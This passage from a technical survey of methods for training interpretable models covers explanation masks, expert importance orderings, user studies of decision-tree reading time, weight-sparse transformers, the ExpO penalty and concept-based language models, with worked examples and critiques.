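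These results show that gradient descent can follow such a specification, but the specification was unusually easy to write. The researchers had planted the misleading clues themselves, so a program could fill in every mask correctly. Real users would have to discover the misleading clues first and then mark them by hand.

A color image 32 pixels square has 3,072 values, so a full mask for 50,000 such images has 153.6 million entries. A person can fill in all the entries for a gray square at once by drawing a box around it, so the task takes less work than that number suggests. At 10 seconds and 8 cents per image, 50,000 boxes would take about 139 hours and cost $4,000. The same masks would work for every later run and every value of $\lambda_1$.

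People may not have to mask every image. In a test with tiny artificial images, a network could sort them by the colors of the four corners or by three pixels in the top row. Without masks, it always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the set, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every batch included them. With random batches of 256, an average batch would contain fewer than one of those 50, so most steps would have no penalty.

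A good mask can also greatly reduce the data a network needs. On the same toy images, masking everything except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, instead of the almost 10,000 it needed without a mask.

The human effort required is therefore a weaker objection to masks than to live scoring. The more serious problem is that a mask helps only if someone can mark the unwanted feature. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks may be hard to specify when single input values mean little to users, as with pixels or the lists of numbers that often represent words in language models. Bed numbers and gray squares are easy to mark, but few people could say which of a word's several hundred numbers the model should ignore.

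Someone also has to choose $\lambda_1$. People usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, but this fails if the held-out data contain the same misleading clue, because the model that relies on the clue will score best. The paper recommends raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about equal in size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference in the experiments, but when $\lambda_1$ was far too large, the model did no better than guessing.

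Users who cannot write a mask can use a variant called "find-another-explanation". It trains a network without a mask and computes its input gradients for all the training examples. In each example, it marks the values whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one. Then it trains a second network with a penalty on the marked values, which pushes that network towards a different rule. It adds the second network's most important values to the mask, trains a third network, and continues until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons.

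On the digits, the second network recovered the original accuracy, although nobody had told the program about the gray squares. On the toy images, the second network used the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because there was no third rule to find. However, some later digit networks began to use the gray squares again, and on a collection of newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one network to the next.

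This variant requires much less from people, because recognizing a bad reason is easier than listing every bad reason in advance. But the expert still has to understand the explanations. With pixels or word vectors, that is hard for the same reason that writing the mask was hard.

### Stating an order of importance once

Someone who knows the subject can often say which inputs should matter most without looking at individual examples. *Interpretability-Guided Bi-objective Optimization*, from January 2026, uses judgments of this kind, in pairwise statements that rank one input above another. An expert makes each statement once, for the whole dataset. The statements must not form a cycle, so if blood pressure ranks above age and age above weight, then weight cannot rank above blood pressure.

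Comparing features in pairs takes an expert much less work than writing a mask. The sepsis data in Wu and colleagues' experiments have 35 vital signs and laboratory results. An expert could rank them all with 34 statements, each comparing two neighbors in the list, and comparing every possible pair would take only 595 statements. A mask would have 35 entries for every hourly record of every patient.

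To compare features, the program needs a number for the importance of each one. It starts from a neutral baseline input, moves in small steps towards the real input, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Let $d$ be the batch average of this importance for the feature that should matter more, minus that for the other. If the expert permits differences from $\epsilon$ to $\delta$, the penalty for the pair is

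$$\max(\epsilon - d,\ 0) + \max(d - \delta,\ 0)$$

This is called a hinge penalty, because its graph is flat at zero and then bends into a straight slope. If the difference is 0.02 and the lower bound is 0.05, the penalty is 0.03. Training can reduce it by making the first feature more important or the second less so. Once the difference reaches 0.05, the penalty is zero and no longer affects training. The upper bound penalizes differences that are too large. If it is 0.30, a difference of 0.35 gives a penalty of 0.05.

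When the gradients of the loss and this penalty conflict, the method removes from each the part that opposes the other, then averages the results. For example, suppose the loss has gradient (1, 0) and the penalty has gradient (−3, 1). If the penalty were simply added to the loss, the step would go against the average of these gradients, (−1, 0.5), and increase the loss. Removing the conflicting parts leaves (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1), whose average is (0.05, 0.65). A small enough step against this average reduces both the loss and the penalty.

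The paper's experiment is a weak test of the idea because no expert took part. A small neural network, called the teacher, learned an artificial task with 10 features and 1,000 training examples. The program then extracted an order of importance from the teacher and imposed it on a much simpler linear model. The table gives the results on new data, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Squared error | Penalty for breaking the order |
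|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 1.85 | (source of the order) |
| Linear model, trained for accuracy only | 1,004 | 0.0004 |
| Linear model, trained with the order | 292 | 0.0005 |

The error dropped by 71%, but the model did not follow the order any better. The ordinary linear model already followed it almost perfectly without any penalty, so the experiment cannot show that the method makes a model follow an expert.

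The paper's explanation for the drop in error is that the order steered training towards a better solution. This seems doubtful. A linear model trained with squared error has no inferior solutions where training could get stuck, and adding a requirement cannot lower the best error it can reach on the training data. With 1,000 examples and only 10 features, the result on new data should be similar. The ordinary model's error was 1,004 when 292 was possible, which suggests that it had not finished training. If so, the comparison mainly shows that one procedure trained faster than the other.

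### What people can put into words

A model that obeys an expert's perfect masks and orderings may still be very hard to understand. In the parabola experiment, the network had two inputs and needed both, so a correct mask would have been empty. No ordering of the two inputs would have distinguished a smooth boundary from a jagged one. Wu and colleagues make this objection to the masking method. To work out a prediction, a person needs to know both which features matter and the procedure that turns them into an answer.

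A mask also cannot express the direction of an effect. In the pneumonia case, the doctor knows that asthma makes the disease more dangerous, but can only mark asthma as irrelevant. That would remove the harmful rule without adding the correct one. Ross and colleagues mention penalties that specify a direction as a possible extension. Even a directional penalty on the asthma column might miss other columns that reveal asthma, such as an inhaler prescription.

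Orderings have a similar gap because they concern averages. If the average difference must be at least 0.05, a model could meet this requirement with a difference of 0.10 for half the patients and zero for the rest. The doctor's statement would then be true of the dataset as a whole even though it is false for half the patients.

The bounds are also hard to choose. A doctor may be sure that blood pressure should matter more than age, but has no reason to think that the difference should be 0.05 rather than 0.02. These numbers are in units of the program's importance score, which has no clinical meaning. The 2026 paper suggests taking the bounds from a large teacher model if one is available, and otherwise leaves them to the user.

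Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), opens with a story about a father who wants to teach his son what a sports car is. He finds it hard to explain in words, so he points out examples. The boy concludes that sports cars are red cars. The father could correct him by saying that color doesn't matter. But he could not express that correction as a mask over the pixels of a photograph, because the same pixel values encode the car's color and its shape, so masking them would hide the whole car.

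Ross concludes that people cannot express abstract wishes in terms of input features, and that this prevents training from aiming at the kind of simplicity people find intuitive. He does not test this on users, but the sports car example makes it plausible. The claim is only about translating wishes into features, since the father can easily say what he wants but struggles to express it in pixels.

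One remedy is to let people use their own concepts. Ross imagines an interface where they write rules such as "these pictures are examples of this concept" or "this concept makes that prediction more likely". The program would treat the rules as usually right and turn them into extra terms in the loss. For this to work, the model needs a stable, differentiable internal measure of each concept.

A small experiment used pictures of white squares. In the training pictures, small squares always had a dark background and large ones a light background, so a network could sort them by either size or background brightness. An ordinary network used both. On new pictures where only one clue predicted the answer, it scored about 75%, whichever clue that was.

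Ross then trained another network to describe each picture by size and brightness, and gave these descriptions to two classifiers, with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different concepts. Each classifier was nearly perfect on pictures where its concept was the right clue and did no better than guessing on the others. So gradient descent can satisfy a specification about concepts once the concepts exist as numbers. Ross supplied those numbers by training the describing network on the correct sizes and brightnesses, but nobody has a similar list of correct values for "easy to follow".

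Even with the right concepts, people have to choose a level of detail. The thesis borrows an example from the psychologist Frank Keil, in which someone explains why a man boarded a train from New Haven to New York. A good explanation is that he had tickets for a Broadway show. It is accurate but useless to say that he moved his right foot from the platform onto the train, or that he believed the train would take him to New York. The best level depends on what the listener already knows and wants to find out, so a user who chose it before training would have to foresee what people will later ask about the model. Ross also suspects that no list of concepts will be enough for users who think in stories.

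People can still state some useful requirements in advance. Intensive-care doctors can say which groups of patients call for different rules, and a bank can forbid a lending model to use certain information. People have much more trouble describing clarity itself, though they may notice when a finished model lacks it. A sepsis specialist who looked at decision trees from Wu and colleagues' experiments found that one predicted a high risk of death for some young patients without organ failure and a low risk for others with it. He could hardly have written a rule against this before he saw it. Recognition is also unreliable, since people can feel that they understand something when they do not. Colin and colleagues found their participants most confident about one of the models they understood least.

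## Asking people about a few finished models

If people judge models only after training, they don't slow the training down, and each model stays the same while they study it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Isaac Lage and colleagues trained hundreds of accurate models, then ran short user studies on a few of them to find one that people could follow easily. They timed people on a task instead of asking for their opinion.

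### From a penalty to a prior

Lage and colleagues state the goal in terms of probability. They look for the model $M$ that maximizes

$$p(X \mid M)\, p(M)$$

where $X$ is the data. The first factor, the likelihood, is high for models that fit the data well. The second factor, the prior, expresses a preference among models before anyone looks at the data. Maximizing this product is the same as minimizing $-\log p(X \mid M) - \log p(M)$, so the first term acts as the loss and the second as the penalty $\lambda\Psi$. For example, a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda |w|}$ gives the penalty $\lambda |w|$, which is the L1 penalty.

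Here the prior comes from a user study, so nobody has to write a formula for it. But each value of $p(M)$ requires a new study, while calculating the likelihood takes little compute. The researchers therefore dealt with accuracy first, training a pool of models for each of four datasets and accepting only those above an accuracy threshold.

| Dataset | What the models predict | Pool | Accuracy required | For comparison |
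|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | An artificial label | 500 decision trees | 90% | Slightly more than the easy features allow |
| Mushroom | Edible or poisonous | 500 decision trees | 95% | Trees can reach 100% |
| Census | Income above $50,000 | 500 decision trees | 80% | Trees can reach 83% |
| Covertype | Type of forest | 250 neural networks | 75% | A simple linear method reaches 71% |

The likelihood is flat above the threshold, so further accuracy doesn't raise it. The threshold therefore replaces $\lambda$, and is probably easier to set. A doctor may know how many errors are tolerable, but not how much accuracy to give up to save a second of reading time. However, the search ignores real differences in accuracy above the threshold. A tree that classifies mushrooms could make 80 mistakes on the 1,600 validation mushrooms and still have the same likelihood as a perfect tree.

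In the published reviews of *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, one referee asked whether the probabilistic language was necessary. It doesn't seem to be, since the method amounts to finding the most readable model among those that are accurate enough.

The models in the pool also need to differ. For the trees, the program randomly varied settings such as the maximum depth and the smallest number of examples allowed at an endpoint. For the networks, it trained up to four together and pushed them to respond to different inputs.

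### Scoring a model by reading time

In the user study, a participant sees a decision tree and one example's values for the features in that tree, and has to work out the tree's prediction. The human-interpretability score of model $M$ on example $x$ is

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max(0,\ T_{\max} - T(x, M))$$

where $T(x, M)$ is the participants' mean response time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap that limits the effect of very slow answers. If the cap is 60 seconds, a mean time of 20 seconds gives a score of 40, and any mean time above 60 gives zero. The prior $p(M)$ is proportional to the average score over all examples, which the researchers estimate from a small sample.

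This measures simulatability directly. Lage and colleagues chose it because they had no particular use for the models in mind, and they note that another task, such as finding a model's errors, could replace it.

Nobody can trace a neural network by hand, so the program uses a modified version of LIME. It creates 10,000 variations of each example, then tries deeper and deeper decision trees, up to a depth of 10, until one gives the same output as the network on at least 90% of the held-out variations.

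For some examples, the network gives nearly the same answer to every variation, so there is nothing for a tree to explain. Those examples get the full score, as if they took no time to read. If the cap is 60 seconds, 30% of examples need a tree, and people take 20 seconds on each, the network's score is $0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 60 = 54$.

A referee objected that a network could be easy to explain near each example but opaque as a whole. The objection is serious because a network could score well even if every example needed a different tree. The researchers tested this part of the method only in simulation, so there is no evidence about how people would cope with it.

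### Choosing the next model to test

Testing every tree in a pool would take 500 user studies, so the method uses a Gaussian process. This statistical technique predicts unmeasured values from the measured values of similar items and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Two trees count as similar if they rely on the same features to about the same degree.

The calculation is short when people have tested only one tree. Suppose we expect reading times of about 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10, and people take 24 seconds on the first tree. For an untested tree whose similarity to the first is $k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted time and its uncertainty are

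$$\mu = 30 + k(24 - 30), \qquad \sigma = 10\sqrt{1 - k^2}$$

The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

$$a(M) = \mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)$$

This is a lower confidence bound, an optimistic guess at how fast people might read the tree. The number $\kappa$ sets how optimistic the guess is, and Lage and colleagues found that $\kappa = 1$ worked well. The table applies the rule to three invented trees.

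| Untested tree | Similarity to the tested tree | Predicted time | Uncertainty | Bound with $\kappa = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 24.6 | 4.4 | 20.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| C | 0 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

The rule chooses B, although A has the best predicted time. A is so much like the first tree that people would probably take about 24 seconds again, while there is a fair chance that they would be much faster with B. With $\kappa = 0$ the rule would choose A, and with $\kappa = 3$ it would choose C. Once people have read B, the program updates its predictions and chooses again.

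Engineers call this procedure Bayesian optimization and use it when each measurement takes a lot of time or money. The tutorial *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) includes a version in which an expert reviews the program's candidates and can reject them all and suggest another.

The predictions depend on the measure of similarity, and a referee doubted that this one captures what matters to readers. Suppose one tree uses two features, and another uses the same two plus ten that have very little effect. The program rates the two trees as very similar, but the second is much harder to read. A third tree that uses two different features could be just as easy to read as the first, yet the program would rate those two as having little in common.

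The program also treated the mean response times as almost exact, though each mean came from only a few people. So a lucky result on one tree could distort the predictions for all similar trees.

### Simulations with proxies in place of people

Lage and colleagues ran simulations with a proxy in place of the human score. The four proxies were the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features used anywhere in it. In each simulation they found the best model by one proxy and looked up its rank by another, which was sometimes very bad.

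A tree can have a shorter average path than another tree and still be much larger. Suppose a tree settles 90% of cases with its first question and sends the rest through a full tree five questions deep. Its average path is only 1.5 questions long, but it contains 32 questions. A full tree two questions deep has an average path of 2 but contains only 3 questions.

The researchers then compared a rough estimate of the correct proxy with a precise estimate of a wrong one. They calculated the correct proxy on a small number of examples, as a user study would have to, and the wrong proxy on 1,000. Using the rough estimate often led to better models, though it required more examples for networks than for trees.

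This supports asking people a few questions instead of trusting a convenient formula. But the simulation's only source of error was the choice of examples. Real response times also vary from person to person, so the human measure would be noisier than the simulated one.

Finally, they compared the search with random choice, letting each method test ten models. The search did better for every proxy. Random choice can do fairly well, since the best of ten trees drawn at random from 500 would rank about 45th on average.

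### Timing real readers

A pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, showed how much response times vary. Each worker answered 16 questions about one tree for $2. Workers were hard to call back each time the program chose a new tree, so different people had to read different trees.

The 33 workers who read a tree with medium-length paths took 31.6 seconds on average, and the 24 who read a tree with long paths took 30.9. The standard errors were about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. The medians, 26.9 and 30.3 seconds, differed in the opposite direction. With that much variation, a 5-second difference would be twice its standard error only with about 70 workers per tree. Lage and colleagues estimated that a full search would cost about $1,000 even with groups as small as the pilot's, and decided against it.

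They turned to graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning, who were willing to read every tree in a search. Comparing each reader's times across trees removes much of the variation between people. If a slow reader takes 40 seconds on one tree and 35 on another, and a quick reader takes 15 and 10, both are 5 seconds faster on the second tree, although the two readers are 25 seconds apart.

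Seven people took part in the census search and nine in the mushroom search. Each search tested ten trees with eight questions per tree, which required about 560 answers for the census search and 720 for the mushroom search. Scoring the speech model throughout training would have required more than a million answers. The number of answers in these searches does not depend on how long the models take to train.

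Mean response times fell over the ten rounds in both searches. One person who took the same quiz ten times became only about 2 seconds faster, so the researchers attribute most of the improvement to better trees rather than practice. That interpretation is reasonable, but one person's results are weak evidence for it.

The mushroom search ended on a tree with few nodes and short paths, and the census search ended on one with few features. The program had no access to these proxy scores, so the results suggest that what makes a tree hard to read depends on the dataset. However, the researchers acknowledge that none of the differences were statistically significant.

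A referee pointed out that the trees people chose were no better than trees chosen using an easily computed proxy. The researchers replied that their work could count as evidence for using such proxies. The referee answered that it would be easier to get that evidence by varying trees along each proxy and timing people on them.

The referee seems right about this. These searches did not find a kind of readability that the formulas had missed. They are more useful for finding out which formula suits a dataset, and a program could then apply that formula as often as training requires.

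### What reading speed leaves out

Response time is also a proxy, even though it is measured on people. The score doesn't depend on whether people answer correctly, so a misleading tree would score well if people answered quickly. This probably made little difference in the experiments, where accuracy was always above 85%, but it could matter with less skilled readers.

A more basic problem is that some users do not want the model they can read fastest. Lage and colleagues cite a medical case that *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrač, 1999) retells from earlier work. A specialist in rheumatic diseases found many of the decision trees for early diagnosis unnatural and complained that they "didn't tell enough", although they were measurably more accurate than medical experts. The program had pruned the trees to improve accuracy, so the researchers invited the specialist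 to put some of the missing branches back. The specialist preferred the larger trees, even though they were less accurate.

Lavrač reports that physicians often disliked short decision trees for describing patients in too little detail. They preferred naive Bayes, which lists every finding with its weight for or against a diagnosis. The weight of finding $v$ for diagnosis $c$ is $\log_2 P(c \mid v) - \log_2 P(c)$, so a symptom that raises the probability from 10% to 20% adds 1. The physicians felt that adding up evidence like this was close to how they made diagnoses.

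Lage and colleagues use this case to argue that proxies such as tree size do not capture everything people want. But the case is equally a problem for their own score, because putting branches back is very unlikely to make a tree faster to read. The specialist wanted to see the reasons a doctor would consider, and reading time does not measure whether a tree shows them.

The model people like best may not be the one that helps them most. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) had people direct a simulated self-driving car using advice that was wrong about 30% of the time. A sentence, a highlighted picture or a decision tree explained the advice. Sentences were the most popular and led to the fewest mistakes overall, but individuals did not always prefer the explanations that helped them most. In a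 second study, a program that balanced each person's preferences against their performance led to fewer mistakes than one that followed preferences alone. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so the results are evidence about what to measure, not about how to choose a trained model.

### Choosing a model for each person

More recent work has let each user have a different model. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) trained 92 models of similar accuracy to predict demand for rental bikes. All were generalized additive models, which add up separate curves for features such as temperature and time of day, so users can look at each curve. The models differed in which features they used, how detailed the curves were and how many pairs of features they combined.

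Users rated the helpfulness of different models on a seven-point scale, and the program converted each rating to +1 or −1. It then favored settings that user had rated well, while still trying others. Of the 108 participants, 53 received a model chosen this way and 55 received one at random. Everyone then used their model to write five pieces of advice for a bike-rental manager.

The chosen models did not help significantly. The average quality of the advice was 1.82 out of 6 with a chosen model and 1.88 with a random one, and the two groups found their models about equally useful. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, or that all the models were already easy to use.

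They also found that the 53 people ended up with 44 different models, which they take as evidence that people have different needs. This is weak evidence, because 53 random draws from 92 models would produce about 40 different ones on average. Their better evidence is that users often rated the same setting consistently but disagreed with each other about it.

In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (2024), a single pathologist chose among three models that classified tumors with the same accuracy, 38%. The pathologist graded pictures of the regions that seemed to matter to each model, from 0 for a region outside the tissue to 5 for one that fitted the carcinoma. In one example, the best model got a 3 and the others got a 1. These grades reward agreement with the expert, and models with such low accuracy may not have learned much worth explaining.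 (Similar methods can choose explanations instead of models, as Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, do by having a user rank a few rules and predicting how that user would rank the rest.)

### The limits of a fixed pool

All of these searches can only return a model that someone has already trained. If every model in the pool is hard to follow, people will only find the least bad one. Lage and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting their trees to a depth of 7, which allows at most 127 questions, so a formula had removed the least readable trees before anyone was timed.

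*VAR* (2025) reports that programs can now list every near-optimal decision tree or generalized additive model for a problem, so for these simple kinds of model the pool no longer has to be a random sample. It also reports that there are interactive tools for browsing the models. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), many real datasets have a large number of models that are about equally accurate, and when there are many, a simple one is more likely to be among them. This makes it more plausible that a good pool contains a readable model.

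This method does not help much with large neural networks. Training 500 small trees takes little compute, but training hundreds of large language models, nearly all of which people would reject, would take an enormous amount. The answers are also hard to reuse, because the Gaussian process compares models by the features of one dataset, whereas a reward model learns a score that can be applied to new outputs.

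People can have more influence if they intervene between rounds of training. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, trained image networks one layer at a time and showed a user what each unit responded to. The user kept the units that matched a recognizable idea, such as a horizontal line, and the program froze them. It then retrained the other units, penalizing them for resembling the frozen ones so that they would learn something new. The program repeated these steps until the user had accepted every unit in the layer or found no more to accept.

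On handwritten digits, the finished network was as accurate as an ordinary one, at 98.4%. Users had only 30 units to judge, so each round needed few answers, but a large network could have millions. Pan and Zhang do not say how many users took part, and they did not test whether anyone could predict the network's output. A user who recognizes every unit might still struggle to predict what all 30 will do together.

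## Writing the property as a formula

A formula can score every version of a model during training, which no group of people can do. To write one, a designer has to pick something a program can measure and guess how it affects people's ability to understand or use the model. For example, a designer might count non-zero weights, assuming that people understand a model better when it has fewer of them. A designer who penalizes tree size assumes that smaller trees are more useful, but the specialist who put branches back into the trees showed that this assumption can be wrong.

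### Few working parts

Many formulas reward sparsity, which means having few non-zero weights, on the assumption that people follow a calculation more easily when it has fewer parts. This is hard to doubt for a single sum, since three terms are easier to check than 3,000. It is less obvious for a whole network, because a sparse network may still have millions of weights, each of which may serve several purposes.

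In an ordinary, "dense" transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, nearly all the weights are non-zero, and neurons often respond to patterns that make no sense to people. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI hoped that neurons with only a few connections would be easier to understand. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

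This method works even though a count of weights has no slope. At each step, the program updates all the weights to reduce the ordinary loss. Then it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the limit is two weights and an update produces 0.50, −0.30, 0.05 and 0.02, the last two become zero. The program still computes gradients for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if a later update makes its absolute value larger than that of a weight that was kept.

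Training starts with a dense model and usually reduces the number of non-zero weights allowed steadily over the first half of the run. The program also tries to leave each neuron at least four non-zero weights, because otherwise more neurons would stop activating. The designer sets the limit on non-zero weights directly, so there is no $\lambda$, and gradient descent finds the lowest loss it can within that limit.

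The researchers also tried Louizos's random gates, which smooth the count so that it has a gradient. On a toy language task, the gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, the gated model often shut off all its weights and stopped learning, so the researchers had to limit the penalty.

The number of non-zero weights describes the whole model, but people usually want to understand one behavior at a time. Gao and colleagues therefore judged their models by a second formula, the size of the circuit that performs a task. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network that can perform it.

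The program gives every node (a neuron or a channel) an on-off switch. When a node is off, its value stays at its average over the training data, so it carries no information about the current example. The search minimizes the task loss plus a small penalty for each node that is on. Switches have no slope either, so the program uses the slope of a sigmoid to update them. The program looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right answer.

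The score for each task is the number of edges in its circuit, meaning the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. The overall score is the geometric mean over the 20 tasks, which stops one huge circuit from dominating. For example, circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges have a geometric mean of 100 but an ordinary average of 505.

By this measure, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar loss on the training task. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. At the end of the string, a later part of the network uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's output from there. The copied value determines which mark the model writes.

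Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. The researchers realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and they found that the full model failed on long lists. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too. This is better evidence of understanding than a low edge count, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen.

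However, the people who understood these circuits were the researchers themselves. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They acknowledge that circuit size is a proxy that doesn't capture everything people mean by interpretability.

A node is easier to describe if it is simply on or off than if its exact value matters, so another test replaced each node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. The results were noisy, but the change generally did less harm to models with more non-zero weights. So removing weights made the circuits smaller but also made their nodes harder to treat as switches. A designer who used switch-like nodes as the proxy for interpretability would therefore choose a different model from one who used small circuits.

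With the total number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but increased its loss. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights did better on both measures, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because the zeros are scattered irregularly and modern chips are fastest on solid blocks of numbers. The researchers think that models of this kind are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

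A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), looks at single weights, which is close to Lipton's idea of decomposability. It reports that people can make sense of a substantial fraction of the individual non-zero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in dense models. It also points out that the zeros are trivially interpretable. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, almost any sparse model will have a high share of interpretable weights, so the share among the non-zero ones is much more informative.

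### Explanations that hold nearby

A model with many parts can still behave simply near any one input. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat et al., 2020) introduces a penalty called ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization) that encourages this behavior. ExpO is based on two assumptions. The first is that people can read a linear explanation, which gives each feature one number for how much it raises or lowers the prediction. The second is that such an explanation is useful when it correctly predicts how the model would respond to a small change in the input.

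For each training point $x$, the program samples $m$ points $x'_1, \dots, x'_m$ near $x$ and computes the model's predictions for them. It then fits a linear model to those predictions and measures how badly it fits:

$$R(f, x) = \min_{\beta} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( f(x'_j) - \beta^\top x'_j \right)^2$$

Here $f$ is the model in training and $\beta$ contains the coefficients of the linear explanation. The penalty term is the average of $R$ over the training points, weighted by $\lambda$.

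For example, suppose a model predicts a hospital stay of $x^2$ days from a severity score $x$, and the program samples scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The predictions are 0.25, 1 and 2.25 days. The best-fitting straight line (if a constant feature supplies the intercept) gives 0.17, 1.17 and 2.17. It misses by 0.08, 0.17 and 0.08, so the penalty is about 0.014. If the model predicted $2x^2$ days instead, every miss would double and the penalty would quadruple to about 0.056. A model whose predictions lie on a straight line has no penalty, however steep the line is.

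Gradient descent can use this penalty because a formula gives the best $\beta$ directly from the predictions, so the program can compute how the mismatch changes with the model's parameters. LIME itself may be too slow for this or have no usable gradient.

ExpO still takes a lot of computation when there are many features. A linear model with 102 coefficients can fit 102 points exactly, which would make the penalty zero, so a dataset with 102 features needs more than 102 extra predictions for each training point. Plumb and colleagues also tried a version that reduces the computation by varying one randomly chosen feature at a time. It also improved the explanations, but by less on average.

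The experiments compared ordinary networks with ExpO networks on seven prediction problems and one medical classification problem. The table shows four of these. The mismatch is the error of LIME's explanations on new data. Lower is better in every column.

| What the model predicts | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, ExpO | Mismatch, ordinary | Mismatch, ExpO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
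| Crime in communities | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 |
| House prices | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 |
| Release years of songs | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 |

The mismatch fell by 28% to 92% in these four cases. Prediction error dropped significantly for crime and songs and stayed about the same for houses and wine. On the medical problem, predicting deaths in hospital, ExpO at least halved the mismatch and did not affect accuracy. So on these small problems, choosing the readable solution reduced accuracy little or not at all.

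The explanations also became shorter. For one house, LIME's explanation of the ordinary model had 11 non-zero coefficients after rounding, compared with 7 for a model trained with the version that needs less computation.

#### The user study

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether people benefited. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a house with a predicted price and had to raise the prediction into a target range. They could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and the explanation showed how much each change should add to the prediction. After each change, they saw a new prediction and a new explanation.

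Each participant worked with both models side by side, starting from the same house, and did five rounds. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't use what they knew about houses. They recruited 60 people and excluded 6 who had at least one extremely long round, which they attributed to random clicking.

The remaining 54 people needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one, a statistically significant difference. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose the ExpO model's, 11 chose the ordinary model's and 15 had no preference. The results were similar when the researchers asked which explanations better matched how the price changed.

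This is good evidence that the proxy remained useful after training optimized it. But the task closely matched the formula, because ExpO rewards explanations that predict the effect of small changes and the participants had to choose small changes. The task was also easier with the ExpO model for a simple program that relied only on the explanations. The study therefore shows that people can use accurate explanations, but not that they understood the model in any broader sense.

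Some people preferred the ordinary model because its explanations suggested larger changes, or because they reached the target more easily with it. The researchers suspect that its unpredictable jumps sometimes landed in the target range by luck.

ExpO also favors different models than a penalty on tree size does. A decision tree gives the same answer across a region and then jumps at the boundary, so a straight line can fit it badly. Plumb and colleagues note that LIME has difficulty explaining even small trees. A tree with seven questions could therefore be easy to read and still score poorly under ExpO.

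The formula also doesn't measure whether the model's reasons are good. If the pneumonia model treats asthma as a sign of low risk, a linear explanation can describe this exactly, and the penalty will be zero. A doctor would have a better chance of noticing the error, but would still have to correct it another way, such as with a mask.

### Predictions made of named concepts

The two methods so far explain a prediction in terms of weights or input features. These are not much help with language models, since a weight has no obvious name and a single input word reveals little about how the model interpreted it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, developed by the company Guide Labs. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters and builds its predictions out of concepts, many of which have names.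 The assumption is that people can understand a prediction if they can see which named concepts contributed to it and by how much.

Just before it predicts a word, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Steerling-8B replaces that list with a sum of three parts. The first comes from known concepts, which have names, and the second from unknown concepts, which are unnamed and which the model learns on its own. The third, the residual, contains whatever the other two missed.

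The last stage of the model is linear, so the score of each candidate word also splits exactly into three parts. For example, a word's score of 3.5 might consist of 2.0 from known concepts, 1.0 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The architecture guarantees this, but it doesn't guarantee that a concept named "sports" has anything to do with sports, or that the residual is small. Those properties depend on the training objective:

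$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The first term is the language-modeling loss, which measures how well the model fills in hidden words. The other three are penalties.

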